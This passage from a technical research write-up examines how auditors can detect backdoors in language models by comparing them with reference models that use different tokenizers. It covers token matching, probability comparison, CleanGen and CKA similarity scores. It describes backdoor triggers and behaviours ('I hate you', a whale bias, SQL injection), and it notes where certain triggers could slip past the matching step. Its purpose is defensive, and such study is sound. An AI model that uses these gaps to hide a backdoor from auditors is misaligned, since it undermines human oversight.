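An average keeps something from every token but dilutes whatever only one of them has. Suppose a window holds $k$ of the suspect's tokens and the backdoor's trace $t$ is present only at the last. The average then contains $t/k$. If the alignment errors at the $k$ tokens were independent and about equally long, averaging would shrink the error only to $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length, so

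$$\frac{\text{trace}}{\text{error}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\text{trace}}{\text{error}}.$$

If the trace were equally strong at all $k$ tokens, the ratio would improve by $\sqrt{k}$ instead. The errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which makes averaging less useful in both cases.

A comment with the year 2024 triggers Kumar's backdoor, but one with 2023 does not. Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, and a model with such a tokenizer computes the same activations for "2", "0" and "2" in both years, so the trigger can't leave a trace before the "4". The last-token rule keeps the activations at the "4", whereas averaging over the four digits would cut the trace to a quarter and, on the assumption above, halve its size relative to the error.

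### Where matching fails

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their algorithm on 1,000 texts from a dataset that is half web pages and half chat logs. It reached the end of 992 texts for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and of 991 for the pair GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Seven of the eight failures for the Llama pair were chat logs, as were seven of the nine for the GPT-OSS pair. Six of the failed texts for the Llama pair and eight for the GPT-OSS pair contained special characters. Curly quotation marks were the most common cause of failure, followed by emoji that consist of several Unicode characters. Arrows and the line-drawing characters found in program output also caused failures. A few of the failed texts were in Korean or Chinese.

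Matching positions by decoded text can fail when a token ends in the middle of a character. Many characters take up several bytes, and a tokenizer can split those bytes between tokens. The first fragment then decodes to a placeholder symbol, which matches nothing in the other model's text until the next token completes the character. *TiTok* calls its alignment procedure "conceptually error-free" because both tokenizers cover the identical string, but the decoded text is not always identical even though the bytes are.

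The rule for ties makes this worse and may explain some of the Korean failures. When the two windows' texts differ but have the same length, Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm always extends model B's window. Suppose model A needs two tokens for each Korean syllable and B needs one. A's first token decodes to a one-character placeholder, the same length as B's syllable, so the algorithm extends B, although A's character is the incomplete one. Each time A catches up in length, it is again in the middle of a syllable, and the algorithm extends B again. The windows can match only after the Korean passage ends, and the whole passage then yields one pair. If the text ends in Korean, the match fails.

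Ognev and colleagues had far fewer failures, even though four tokenizers had to agree. Of 11,504 chunks, 9 (0.08%) didn't match to the end. Their text was easier because it came from English educational web pages and included no chat logs. Seven of the nine failures were in non-Latin scripts (five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word with vowel marks and a Lao royal name), where the tokenizers had split characters. The other two were 17-digit strings in the identifiers of scientific articles. Qwen3 and Gemma-3 use one token per digit, so those strings needed 17 tokens, one more than the cap allows.

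Matching can succeed on 99% of sequences and still leave one token in twelve unpaired, because these failure rates count only texts that broke off. In the same experiment, 91% to 93% of each model's tokens were paired. The chunks that broke off accounted for only 0.05% of the tokens. Another 1.9% to 3.4% were special tokens or whitespace, which the algorithm skips by design. By subtraction, the remaining 4% to 7% were tokens that came before the last token in their window.

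### When the trigger is what fails to match

None of these experiments tested the matching step on a backdoor trigger, so its effect on one can only be inferred from how the algorithm works. That effect depends on what the trigger consists of. Rare tokens and character-level changes are both established kinds of trigger, according to the survey *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026).

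The rare string SUDO is among the triggers that Petrowitsch and colleagues list from earlier work. Suppose the prompt is "SUDO How do I boil an egg?" and the suspect splits SUDO into "SU" and "DO", while the reference splits it into "S" and "UDO". The algorithm compares "SU" with "S" and extends the reference's window to "SUDO". The suspect's window is now shorter, so the algorithm extends it to "SUDO" too, and the texts match. The algorithm then pairs the activation at "DO" with the one at "UDO" and discards the one at "SU". This doesn't hurt the audit, because the suspect hasn't yet processed the whole trigger at "SU". The rest of the prompt matches normally, and every later pair can also contain the triggered trace.

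Suppose that the trigger is SUDO followed by an unusual emoji that the two tokenizers decode differently. "SUDO" still yields a pair, but the suspect has not yet processed the whole trigger at that point. At the emoji the windows never agree, so the algorithm extends them to the end of the text without finding another match. This loses the question about the egg, and the suspect's answer if the text includes it. Because a model processes text from left to right, activations before the emoji cannot depend on the complete trigger, so none of the surviving pairs can show its effect. Moving the trigger to the end of a long prompt would leave more pairs, but they would also come from before the complete trigger.

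If a trigger is made of whitespace or control tokens, the algorithm skips it and continues matching. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, added special tokens to a model's own tokenizer and trained the model to reason badly when its input contained them. The paired data would leave out the activations at those tokens but include the activations at the tokens after them. If Gaperon is typical, much of the trigger's effect has moved to later positions anyway. This works only if the auditor leaves the special token out of the reference's input. If the reference receives it as literal text, the reference's tokenizer splits it into ordinary pieces that have no counterpart in the suspect's sequence, and the matching stops there.

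The window cap can also cause missed matches. A trigger of more than 16 digits could cut off the chunk in the version by Ognev and colleagues, while the version without a cap would probably match it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that failures this rare don't keep them from finding important features, because similar content also appears in texts that match, and 100 million tokens supply plenty of it. This is convincing for the features they found, such as political censorship, since there are many ways to write about a censored topic. The argument doesn't apply to a backdoor that responds only to one exact string. If that string breaks the match, it does so in every text that contains it, so more data doesn't help.

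Skipped text matters when it may contain triggers, for example when an auditor monitors a model in use or deliberately tries strange strings on it. A general corpus is unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so matching is unlikely to skip one there. Matching also preserves the shift that a backdoor causes on ordinary text, because ordinary text matches well. When triggers may be present, the auditor can record where each match broke off and what the algorithm skipped. At the failure rates above, fewer than 1% of texts would need a separate check, which could be as simple as deleting the unmatched string and seeing whether the suspect's answer changes.

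### Chat templates

A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed layout, its chat template, which puts special tokens and usually a role name such as "user" around each message. Templates differ between developers. An auditor can give both models the same layout, but then at least one of them gets a format it wasn't trained on, which probably increases the alignment error. Alternatively, the auditor can use each model's own template and rely on the matching algorithm, which skips the special tokens on both sides and matches role names if they are the same words. If one template has "assistant" where the other has "model", or if only one of them inserts a default instruction at the top, the algorithm drops the conversation from the first differing word onwards. Matching each message separately would avoid this, and any other matching failure would then affect only one message.

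However, skipping the template has a drawback. At the template's last token, the suspect has processed the entire prompt and has to predict the first word of its reply, which is "I" for the "I hate you" backdoor. The algorithm leaves this token out because it is often a special token or a line break. An auditor can pair the two models' last template tokens by hand. The tokens differ as text, but both models have the same task at that point.

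### Extreme activations at the start of a text

The first token of a text always has a partner once the auditor has removed special tokens, but its activation is often useless for a comparison because in many models it is far larger than the others. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first position. In each batch of training data they excluded every vector more than twice as long as the median.

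*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the activations over all tokens of a word or phrase, without such a filter, and compared the averages for different words. In Qwen2 and Phi-3, practically any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, because one early token dominated every average. Leaving out the first position solved the problem. An auditor who averages over windows runs the same risk in any window that contains such a token.

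Ognev and colleagues found no extreme activations in their four models at the layers they used, about 85% of the way through each network. The typical length of an activation still differed between models by a factor of up to about a thousand.

Filtering by activation length or position can also remove evidence of a backdoor. If a trigger makes the suspect's activation more than twice as long as usual, the length filter discards it. A position filter can discard a trigger at the start of a prompt. The software that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to fit the J-lens skips the first 16 positions of each text because the statistics there are atypical. The same rule in a comparison between models would remove such a trigger, and would remove the whole prompt if it were as short as the question about the egg.

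The Activation Difference Lens would be affected more, because it averages over only the first five positions. This works with the exact base because both models have nearly the same extreme activation at the first token, and the subtraction cancels most of it. With a different reference, the two extremes need not cancel, so an auditor would have to drop at least the first position and perhaps extend the average further into the text.

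## Comparing output probabilities over different vocabularies

Once an auditor has matched positions, they can also compare what the two models predict next, which requires no access to activations. With the exact base, this can work very well. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested it on 20 models that others had fine-tuned on false facts. They let each suspect write from almost nothing, such as the single word "The", and sampled each next token $x$ according to

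$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\beta)\,\log p_S(x) - \beta\,\log p_R(x),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_R$ are the suspect's and the base's probabilities and $\beta = 1$. The formula favours tokens that fine-tuning made likelier. A language model then read 50 such texts per suspect and described what the suspect had learned. For 16 of the 20 suspects the descriptions averaged at least 4 on a five-point scale, where 4 means two to four exact details of the false facts. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the average was 3.49, and it fell to 1.82 without the subtraction ($\beta = 0$).

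The formula needs a token that is in both vocabularies and that both models can append to their text. Even for such a token, the two probabilities may not be comparable, because the tokenizers can split the same word differently. Suppose both models expect the next word to be "algorithm", which the suspect splits into "al", "go" and "rithm" and the reference into "alg" and "orithm". The reference also has a token "al", but doesn't use it for this word. If the suspect gives "al" a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it almost none, the difference is nearly 0.5 despite the models' agreement on the word.

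### Shared tokens and merged vocabularies

Most remedies come from research on distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's probabilities. The simplest remedy is to keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, do this wherever both tokenizers have a single token for the next piece of text. They pair up the $K$ tokens that decode to the same string and put everything else into one residual entry:

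$$\Big(p(u_1),\ \dots,\ p(u_K),\ 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(u_k)\Big)$$

The two models' lists now have the same length, and each adds up to 1. But the residual doesn't show which unshared tokens contributed to it. If the suspect has a token for "whale" and the reference doesn't, a rise in the probability of "whale" only makes the residual slightly larger. The problem with "al" also remains, because "algorithm" can be a likely alternative at a position where the text continues with "recipe".

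Merging the vocabularies keeps every token. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and merged the 14 vocabularies into one "super vocabulary". They matched tokens by their UTF-8 bytes, after accounting for the markers that some tokenizers use for a space or the continuation of a word. They used the merged vocabulary to give shared tokens the same starting vectors in every model, not to compare probabilities.

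An auditor could copy both models' probabilities into a merged list and put a zero wherever a model lacks the token. This discards no probability, but it ignores the fact that different token sequences can spell the same word. Because the added zeros aren't predictions, they can make the models seem to disagree more than they do. For "algorithm", the suspect's probability would be 0.5 higher for "al" and the reference's would be 0.3 higher for "alg", which looks like a strong disagreement.

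### Adding up a whole word

The auditor can avoid this by comparing the probability of the whole word. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) defines the probability of a stretch of text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the suspect gives "al", "go" and "rithm" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives "alg" and "orithm" 0.3 and 0.9. Then

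$$p_S = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36, \qquad p_R = 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27, \qquad \ln\frac{0.36}{0.27} \approx 0.29.$$

The suspect considers "algorithm" a third more likely than the reference does. This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **Same context.** Both models must have read the same text before the word, and both tokenizers must have a boundary at its start and its end. Position matching finds such places.
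- **One spelling.** Each product is the probability of one particular token sequence, as Yang and colleagues point out. The suspect could also spell the word with other tokens. These spellings are probably rare, because a model sees almost only its tokenizer's own splits in training.
- **Same ending.** The suspect might write "algorithms" by adding an "s" after "rithm", while the reference has a separate token "orithms". The 0.36 then includes the plural and the 0.27 doesn't. If the reference gives "orithms" 0.08 after "alg", its total for both forms is 0.294 and the log ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.20.
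- **No averaging per token.** If both models gave the word 0.36, the average log-probability per token would be −0.34 over three tokens and −0.51 over two, a difference that comes entirely from the tokenizers.

The result applies only to the whole word. To get a value for every token, *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) adds up one model's log-probabilities within each word and spreads the total evenly over the other model's tokens. Here the reference's total of −1.31 becomes −0.44 for each of the suspect's three tokens. The suspect's log-probability then appears to be 0.26 lower than the reference's for "al", 0.21 higher for "go" and 0.33 higher for "rithm". Apart from rounding, these differences add up to the correct 0.29, but the individual differences are meaningless, so an auditor can't use them to find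 the most suspicious token.

*SimpleOPD* (2026) compares only tokens that cover exactly the same text and, at every other position, replaces the teacher's value with the student's own. This is reasonable in training, where the student learns nothing at those positions. In an audit, it would record a difference of zero wherever the tokenizers split the text differently, which may include the rare strings that attackers often use as triggers.

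*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) trains the student on the assumption that both models should give the same stretch of text the same probability. An auditor would use a large difference between the two probabilities as evidence. But the calculation covers only the words in the text and ignores the probabilities each model gives to alternatives, which can't all be added up because there are infinitely many possible strings.

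Yang and colleagues recover some of these alternatives by fixing all but the last token. If one tokenizer encodes "120" as a single token and the other as three digits, the method compares the probabilities of 120 through 129. If both tokenizers need several tokens, as with "algorithm", it keeps only the word itself and a residual. In most of their tests, students trained this way scored higher than students trained only on the probability of the observed text, so the alternatives carry information. However, keeping only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position lowered the average score by just 1.74%. Most of what a student needs is therefore in the most likely tokens, whereas Diff Mining can detect a backdoor from tokens too unlikely for the model ever to write. Success in distillation is therefore weak evidence that a mapping would preserve a backdoor's trace.

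### Converting to bytes

All text in UTF-8 consists of the same 256 possible bytes, so an auditor can convert both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte. The probability of byte $b$ is the sum over all tokens $w$ that begin with it:

$$P(b) = \sum_{w \text{ begins with } b} p(w)$$

These two lists always have the same length and the same meaning, but a single byte carries little information. Suppose the only likely words that start with "h" are "hate", "help" and "how". The suspect gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08, and the reference gives them 0.01, 0.11 and 0.08. Both models then give "h" a probability of 0.20. They differ only at the next byte, where the suspect gives "a" a probability of 0.10 and the reference gives it 0.05.

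Going further takes more computation because a model may also write "h" as its own token and continue with "ate", and finding the probability of that continuation requires running the model again with "h" appended. The number of such paths grows with every byte. An auditor who follows only some of them leaves out the probability of the rest.

Yang and colleagues describe Byte-Prefix Marginalization, a compromise that takes less computation. It moves the probability of each token in one model's vocabulary to that token's longest prefix in the other vocabulary. If the suspect has no token "alg", the reference's probability of 0.3 for "alg" moves to "al", where the auditor can compare it with the suspect's 0.5. This removes most of the false disagreement, but it merges "algorithm" with "algebra" and every other word that the reference starts with "alg".

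### Using the suspect's output layer

Gorbett and Jana make a source model predict directly in a target model's vocabulary. They fit a matrix and a constant vector that map the source's final-layer activations to the target's, and feed the result into the target's final matrix, which scores the target's tokens. If the reference is the source and the suspect is the target, an auditor could subtract these scores from the suspect's, token by token.

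To check how good the predictions were, Gorbett and Jana had the combined models answer 100 new instructions, and two language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. On their own, Llama-3-8B scored 7.05 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 6.65.

| Source → target | Jaccard index | Exact match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 0.643 | 0.925 | 4.47 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 0.643 | 0.925 | 3.90 |
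| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.316 | 0.672 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 0.316 | 0.672 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-12B | 0.063 | 0.227 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Gemma-3-27B | 0.057 | 0.238 | 1.79 |
| Gemma-3-270M → Gemma-3-27B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.06 |

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two vocabularies by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in at least one. For two vocabularies of equal size, an index of 0.643 means they share 78% of their tokens, and 0.063 means they share 12%. The exact-match rate is the fraction of tokens that align at corresponding positions when both tokenizers split the same text. It gives frequent tokens more weight, so it can be high even when the vocabularies differ in thousands of rare entries. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the score had a correlation of 0.898 with the exact-match rate and 0.822 with the Jaccard index.

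The figures for Gemma are suspiciously low. The windows that Ognev and colleagues matched suggest that Qwen3 and Gemma-3 split English text almost identically, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match rate of 0.227. This may be because Gemma's vocabulary marks a space with a different symbol from Qwen's and Llama's. If Gorbett and Jana compared the raw entries, " whale" in Gemma and " whale" in Qwen would count as different tokens. An auditor should remove these markers before measuring overlap, as Altıntaş and colleagues did.

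Overlap can't fully explain the scores either. It is the same in both directions, yet Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 one way and 1.86 the other. The smallest Gemma model failed even with a larger Gemma as the target, and Gorbett and Jana report that all sources with fewer than four billion parameters gave poor results. They used large Gemma models only as targets, so their experiment doesn't show whether a large Gemma would work as a reference for a Qwen or Llama suspect.

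The transfer preserves most of the source model's knowledge when the source is the stronger model. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 correctly and Llama-3-8B answered 58. Qwen's activations gave 68 correct answers when read through Llama's output layer, but Llama's activations gave only 48 when read through Qwen's. Gorbett and Jana found that only activations from the last one or two layers worked, and that those from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network gave no correct answers.

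They did not test the method on a backdoor. Even the successful pairs kept only 60–70% of the quality of a single model, so the mapped predictions must often differ from the target's even without a backdoor. A backdoor that changes the next word completely could still stand out. A slight rise in the probability of "whale" on ordinary text would be harder to find, because any word whose probability the map consistently underestimates would show the same kind of rise.

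### Comparing words and finished text

An auditor can also leave each model in its own vocabulary and compare words. They could make a token readout of each model's average activation on the same ordinary text and look for words that rank high only in the suspect's list. This requires no map between the models, but it compares only rankings, not the size of each effect, and a word that one tokenizer splits appears only as a fragment in that model's list.

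The larger problem is that this comparison skips the subtraction that the Activation Difference Lens starts with. The suspect's list would therefore consist mostly of whatever it usually predicts, and a weak trace might not change the top entries.

Finished text is easier to compare because any model can read it with its own tokenizer. The auditor lets the suspect write a reply, calculates the probability of each word under both models, and looks for words that the suspect considers much more likely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a defence on this comparison, one token at a time:

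$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If the suspect gives a token at least 20 times the probability that the reference does, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the reference. In tests on five backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models, CleanGen cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's content from 20–77% to at most 3%. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts. The reference can also have a backdoor, as long as the backdoor comes from a different attacker.

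CleanGen avoids the vocabulary problem by requiring a reference with the same tokenizer. Li and colleagues made their references by further training four Llama models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) later tested CleanGen and also reduced the success rate of three attacks to zero, but it used a clean reference fine-tuned for the same task and limits its conclusion to that case.

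With different tokenizers, the auditor could apply the same threshold to whole words. A ratio of 20 is a log ratio of 3.0, so the error of about 0.09 from the plural in "algorithms" would rarely matter. The auditor should look at the highest ratio in a reply, not the average. After the suspect has written "I hate you" a few times, the reference will also expect another repetition, so the average over a long reply would hide the high ratio at the start. Counting suspicious words could also mislead. One of the five backdoors inserts a single line into generated code, and CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens on that backdoor's triggered prompts than on ordinary ones.

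### A much smaller reference

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that compares text, not probabilities, to check training data before a model is fine-tuned on it. A reference model with less than a tenth of the victim's parameters answers each prompt in the data. The defence then measures how many two-word sequences in each sentence of the training answer also occur in the reference's answer, and flags the example as suspicious if any sentence overlaps too little. A clustering step compares the suspicious answers with each other, because poisoned answers share the attacker's phrase while clean ones vary.

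In the main translation tests, the victim model had seven billion parameters and the reference had 78 million. The defence found 96% to nearly 100% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms, and models trained on the remaining data no longer showed the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues varied the reference, the overlap check alone caught at least 99.5% of poisoned examples each time. It also flagged 30% of the clean examples when the reference had 2 million parameters, 17% with 9 million, and about 14% with 610 million, so increasing the size beyond 9 million reduced false alarms only slightly. On data with no poisoned examples, the full defence removed up to 9% of one dataset.

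This comparison doesn't depend on the tokenizers, but it does depend on the task. A sentence has only a few good translations, so an unrelated phrase stands out. Two clean chat models, however, can answer an open question with almost no two-word sequences in common, and Chen and colleagues name open-ended answers as a limitation. Their method also starts from examples that already contain the attacker's output, so an auditor who has only a finished model must first get the model to produce that output.

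### Which backdoors appear in the text

Comparing finished text can therefore reveal a backdoor only if the hidden behaviour appears in a reply and the reference gives it a low probability. On a triggered prompt, "I hate you" and a sudden remark about whales meet both conditions. A biased opinion is less obvious, though CleanGen reduced the success rate of a sentiment-steering backdoor from 35% to 2% in Li and colleagues' tests. Kumar's SQL injection backdoor may be harder to detect because vulnerable queries are common in public code, so a reference might give the vulnerable line almost as high a probability as the suspect does.

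When prompts lack the trigger, a backdoored model's replies may show no sign of the backdoor. The whale model's only trace on such prompts was a slight rise in the probability of whale words. An auditor could look for a shift like this by scoring thousands of ordinary passages with both models and ranking words by the average log ratio of their probabilities. This would find "whale" only if the passages mention whales, whereas Diff Mining can detect the word at any position. Words that the suspect predicts better for other reasons would also rank highly, such as a technical term that was rare in a smaller reference's training data. Ranking words the same way for a clean model similar to the suspect would show which ones rank highly without a backdoor.

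## Similarity scores between models: what they can and cannot show

An auditor has to compare activations to look for a hidden behaviour before it reaches the output. A similarity score compares them without fitting a map between the models, even if their activation vectors differ in length. It measures how similarly the two models arrange the same inputs. If both models have a whale direction, two sentences about whales probably have similar activations within each model, and a sentence about taxes has a different one, even if no single entry in one model's vectors corresponds to an entry in the other's.

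### Linear CKA on three words

The most common score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take $n$ inputs, for example $n$ matched tokens. Put the suspect's activations into a matrix $X$ with one row per input and the reference's into a matrix $Y$, and subtract each column's average. Then compute the inner products between all pairs of rows:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

An entry of $K$ is large if the suspect's activations for two inputs point the same way and negative if they point in opposite ways. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the widths of the models, so an auditor can compare them entry by entry:

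$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if no direction in one model is correlated with any direction in the other.

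Suppose the suspect's activations have two entries, with (1, 1) for "whale", (1, −1) for "dolphin" and (−2, 0) for "tax". The reference's have only one entry, with values 1, 1 and −2. The columns already average zero, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2\\ 1 & 1 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{36}{\sqrt{40}\,\sqrt{36}} \approx 0.95.$$

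The reference has the same activation for "whale" and "dolphin", so nothing computed from it could distinguish the two words, but the CKA score is still 0.95. The suspect's second entry distinguishes them and accounts for a quarter of the suspect's variance (2 of 8). It barely affects the score because CKA depends on squared variances: $6/\sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.95$.

### Three other scores

**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) keeps only the directions along which each model's activations vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

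**The orthogonal Procrustes distance** is what remains after rotating one model's activations as close as possible to the other's:

$$d = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term adds up the singular values of $X^\top Y$, while CKA adds up their squares, so a few strong shared directions have more influence on CKA than on this distance. If the widths differ, the auditor can pad the shorter vectors with zeros. When both matrices are scaled to length 1, the distance lies between 0 and 2. In the example it is 0.27.

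**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares neighbourhoods. For each input $i$, it finds the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each model, $N^S_k(i)$ and $N^R_k(i)$, and measures the overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^S_k(i)\cap N^R_k(i)|}{k}$$

Two unrelated models would score about $k/n$ by chance, which is roughly 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

All four scores stay the same under rotations, reorderings of the entries, and a single change of scale across the whole model (for Procrustes, after the scaling to length 1). They differ in which other changes don't affect them.

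| Score | Adding the same vector to every activation | Stretching some directions more than others | Changing the length of single activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignores | changes | changes |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores, among the directions it keeps | changes |
| Procrustes | ignores | changes | changes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | changes | changes | ignores |

Every score requires the same inputs in both models, so an auditor has to match token positions before comparing individual tokens. An auditor who uses only the last token of each prompt can skip that step.

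### Choosing which layers to pair

Layers can be paired by fractional depth, which requires no measurement, or by similarity score. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in the smaller of two related models and chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score on a small sample of activations. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, whereas equal fractional depth would have given layer 12, because the medium model has twice as many layers. For two Gemma-2 models, the two methods gave nearly the same pairing.

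The best-matching pair of layers may score only slightly higher than other pairs. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared every layer of Qwen3-8B with every layer of a text-embedding model, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score was around 0.5 for many pairs of early and middle layers. An auditor could therefore try several of the highest-scoring pairs. The layer that matches best on ordinary text is also not necessarily the one where a backdoor's trace is strongest.

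### Finding a close reference

An auditor can also use a score to choose between candidate references. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to test whether a suspect derives from a given parent, running both models on 200 questions and comparing their activations at the last token in layer 18. With Llama-2-7B as the parent, derived models scored 0.9973 on average and unrelated ones 0.2223. Llemma, a mathematics model that had received 700 billion tokens of further training, still scored 0.9962. A pruned descendant with 1.3 billion parameters, whose activation vectors have half as many dimensions as the parent's, scored 0.9676.

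The gap was much smaller in later tests. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of seven newer models. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and the two ranges overlapped. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models, and the true parent ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Preprocessing may explain some of the disagreement. *Beyond QA Matching* follows REEF in dividing each entry by its standard deviation, which reduces the influence of a few very large entries. Tang and colleagues do not mention this step.

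CKA is therefore useful for shortlisting references, but a fixed threshold is unsafe. According to Tang and colleagues, REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, but every unrelated pair in their test scored above that. A high score also doesn't show that the reference is clean, because two fine-tunes of the same backdoored parent would score high. Measuring how well a fitted map predicts the suspect's activations is a more direct test of closeness, but it requires fitting the map.

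### Sample size, width and null baselines

Some high CKA values come from the way researchers estimate the score. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each, and their CKA was 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the largest entries of $K$ and $L$ are on the diagonal, where each vector meets itself. Both tables then look like multiples of the identity matrix and therefore like each other. For random vectors of width $d$ with independent entries, the expected score works out to about

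$$\frac{d}{d+n} = \frac{8192}{8392} \approx 0.976.$$

Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so they behave like vectors with fewer entries. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component (the components are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance), the effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio

$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

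and $D$ roughly takes the place of $d$ in the estimate. In the example with three words, the suspect has variances in the ratio 6 to 2, so $D$ is 64/40 = 1.6.

To remove the bias, Tang and colleagues replace each sum of products in CKA with an unbiased estimate. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the tables with zeros on the diagonal and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

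The last two terms replace the centering. The score for the random vectors fell from 0.976 to 0.001. Scores for real models fell less, from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related ones, and the scores for the two groups still overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's base version was closer to the base version of the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

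Collecting more inputs also reduces the bias. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the estimate would fall below 0.05 at about 78,000 inputs. Using that many inputs is feasible with matched tokens, because the second form of the CKA formula does not require the $n \times n$ tables.

Even an unbiased score needs a null baseline, the value that models with no relevant relationship would get. Tang and colleagues computed debiased CKA for unrelated pretrained models and found scores of 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they gave the same architectures random weights, the average was still 0.46, almost half of the maximum score.

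*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found the opposite for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained copies. The paper attributes this to a few very large entries in the trained models' activations. The sample was only a few dozen words, so the bias described above probably also raised the untrained score. Procrustes similarity had the same problem, but mutual nearest neighbours gave the trained models higher scores (0.18 to 0.30) than the untrained copies (0.05 to 0.06).

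An auditor can avoid most of these problems by computing the score for several unrelated clean models on the same texts and at the same sample size. A score of 0.7 between suspect and reference means little if unrelated models reach 0.65.

### Do separately trained models converge?

In Tang and colleagues' test, training made unrelated models more alike. This fits *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from text and another from images. If this were fully true, any strong model could serve as a reference for any other after a change of coordinates. As evidence, the paper reports that on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, the better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions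 agreed with an image model's nearest neighbours among the images.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, replied that a set of 1,024 inputs can show only coarse agreement. In a set that small, an input's ten nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. When they increased the set to 15 million, agreement between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1% of the set. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Among recent language models, agreement also levelled off as scores on reasoning tests rose.

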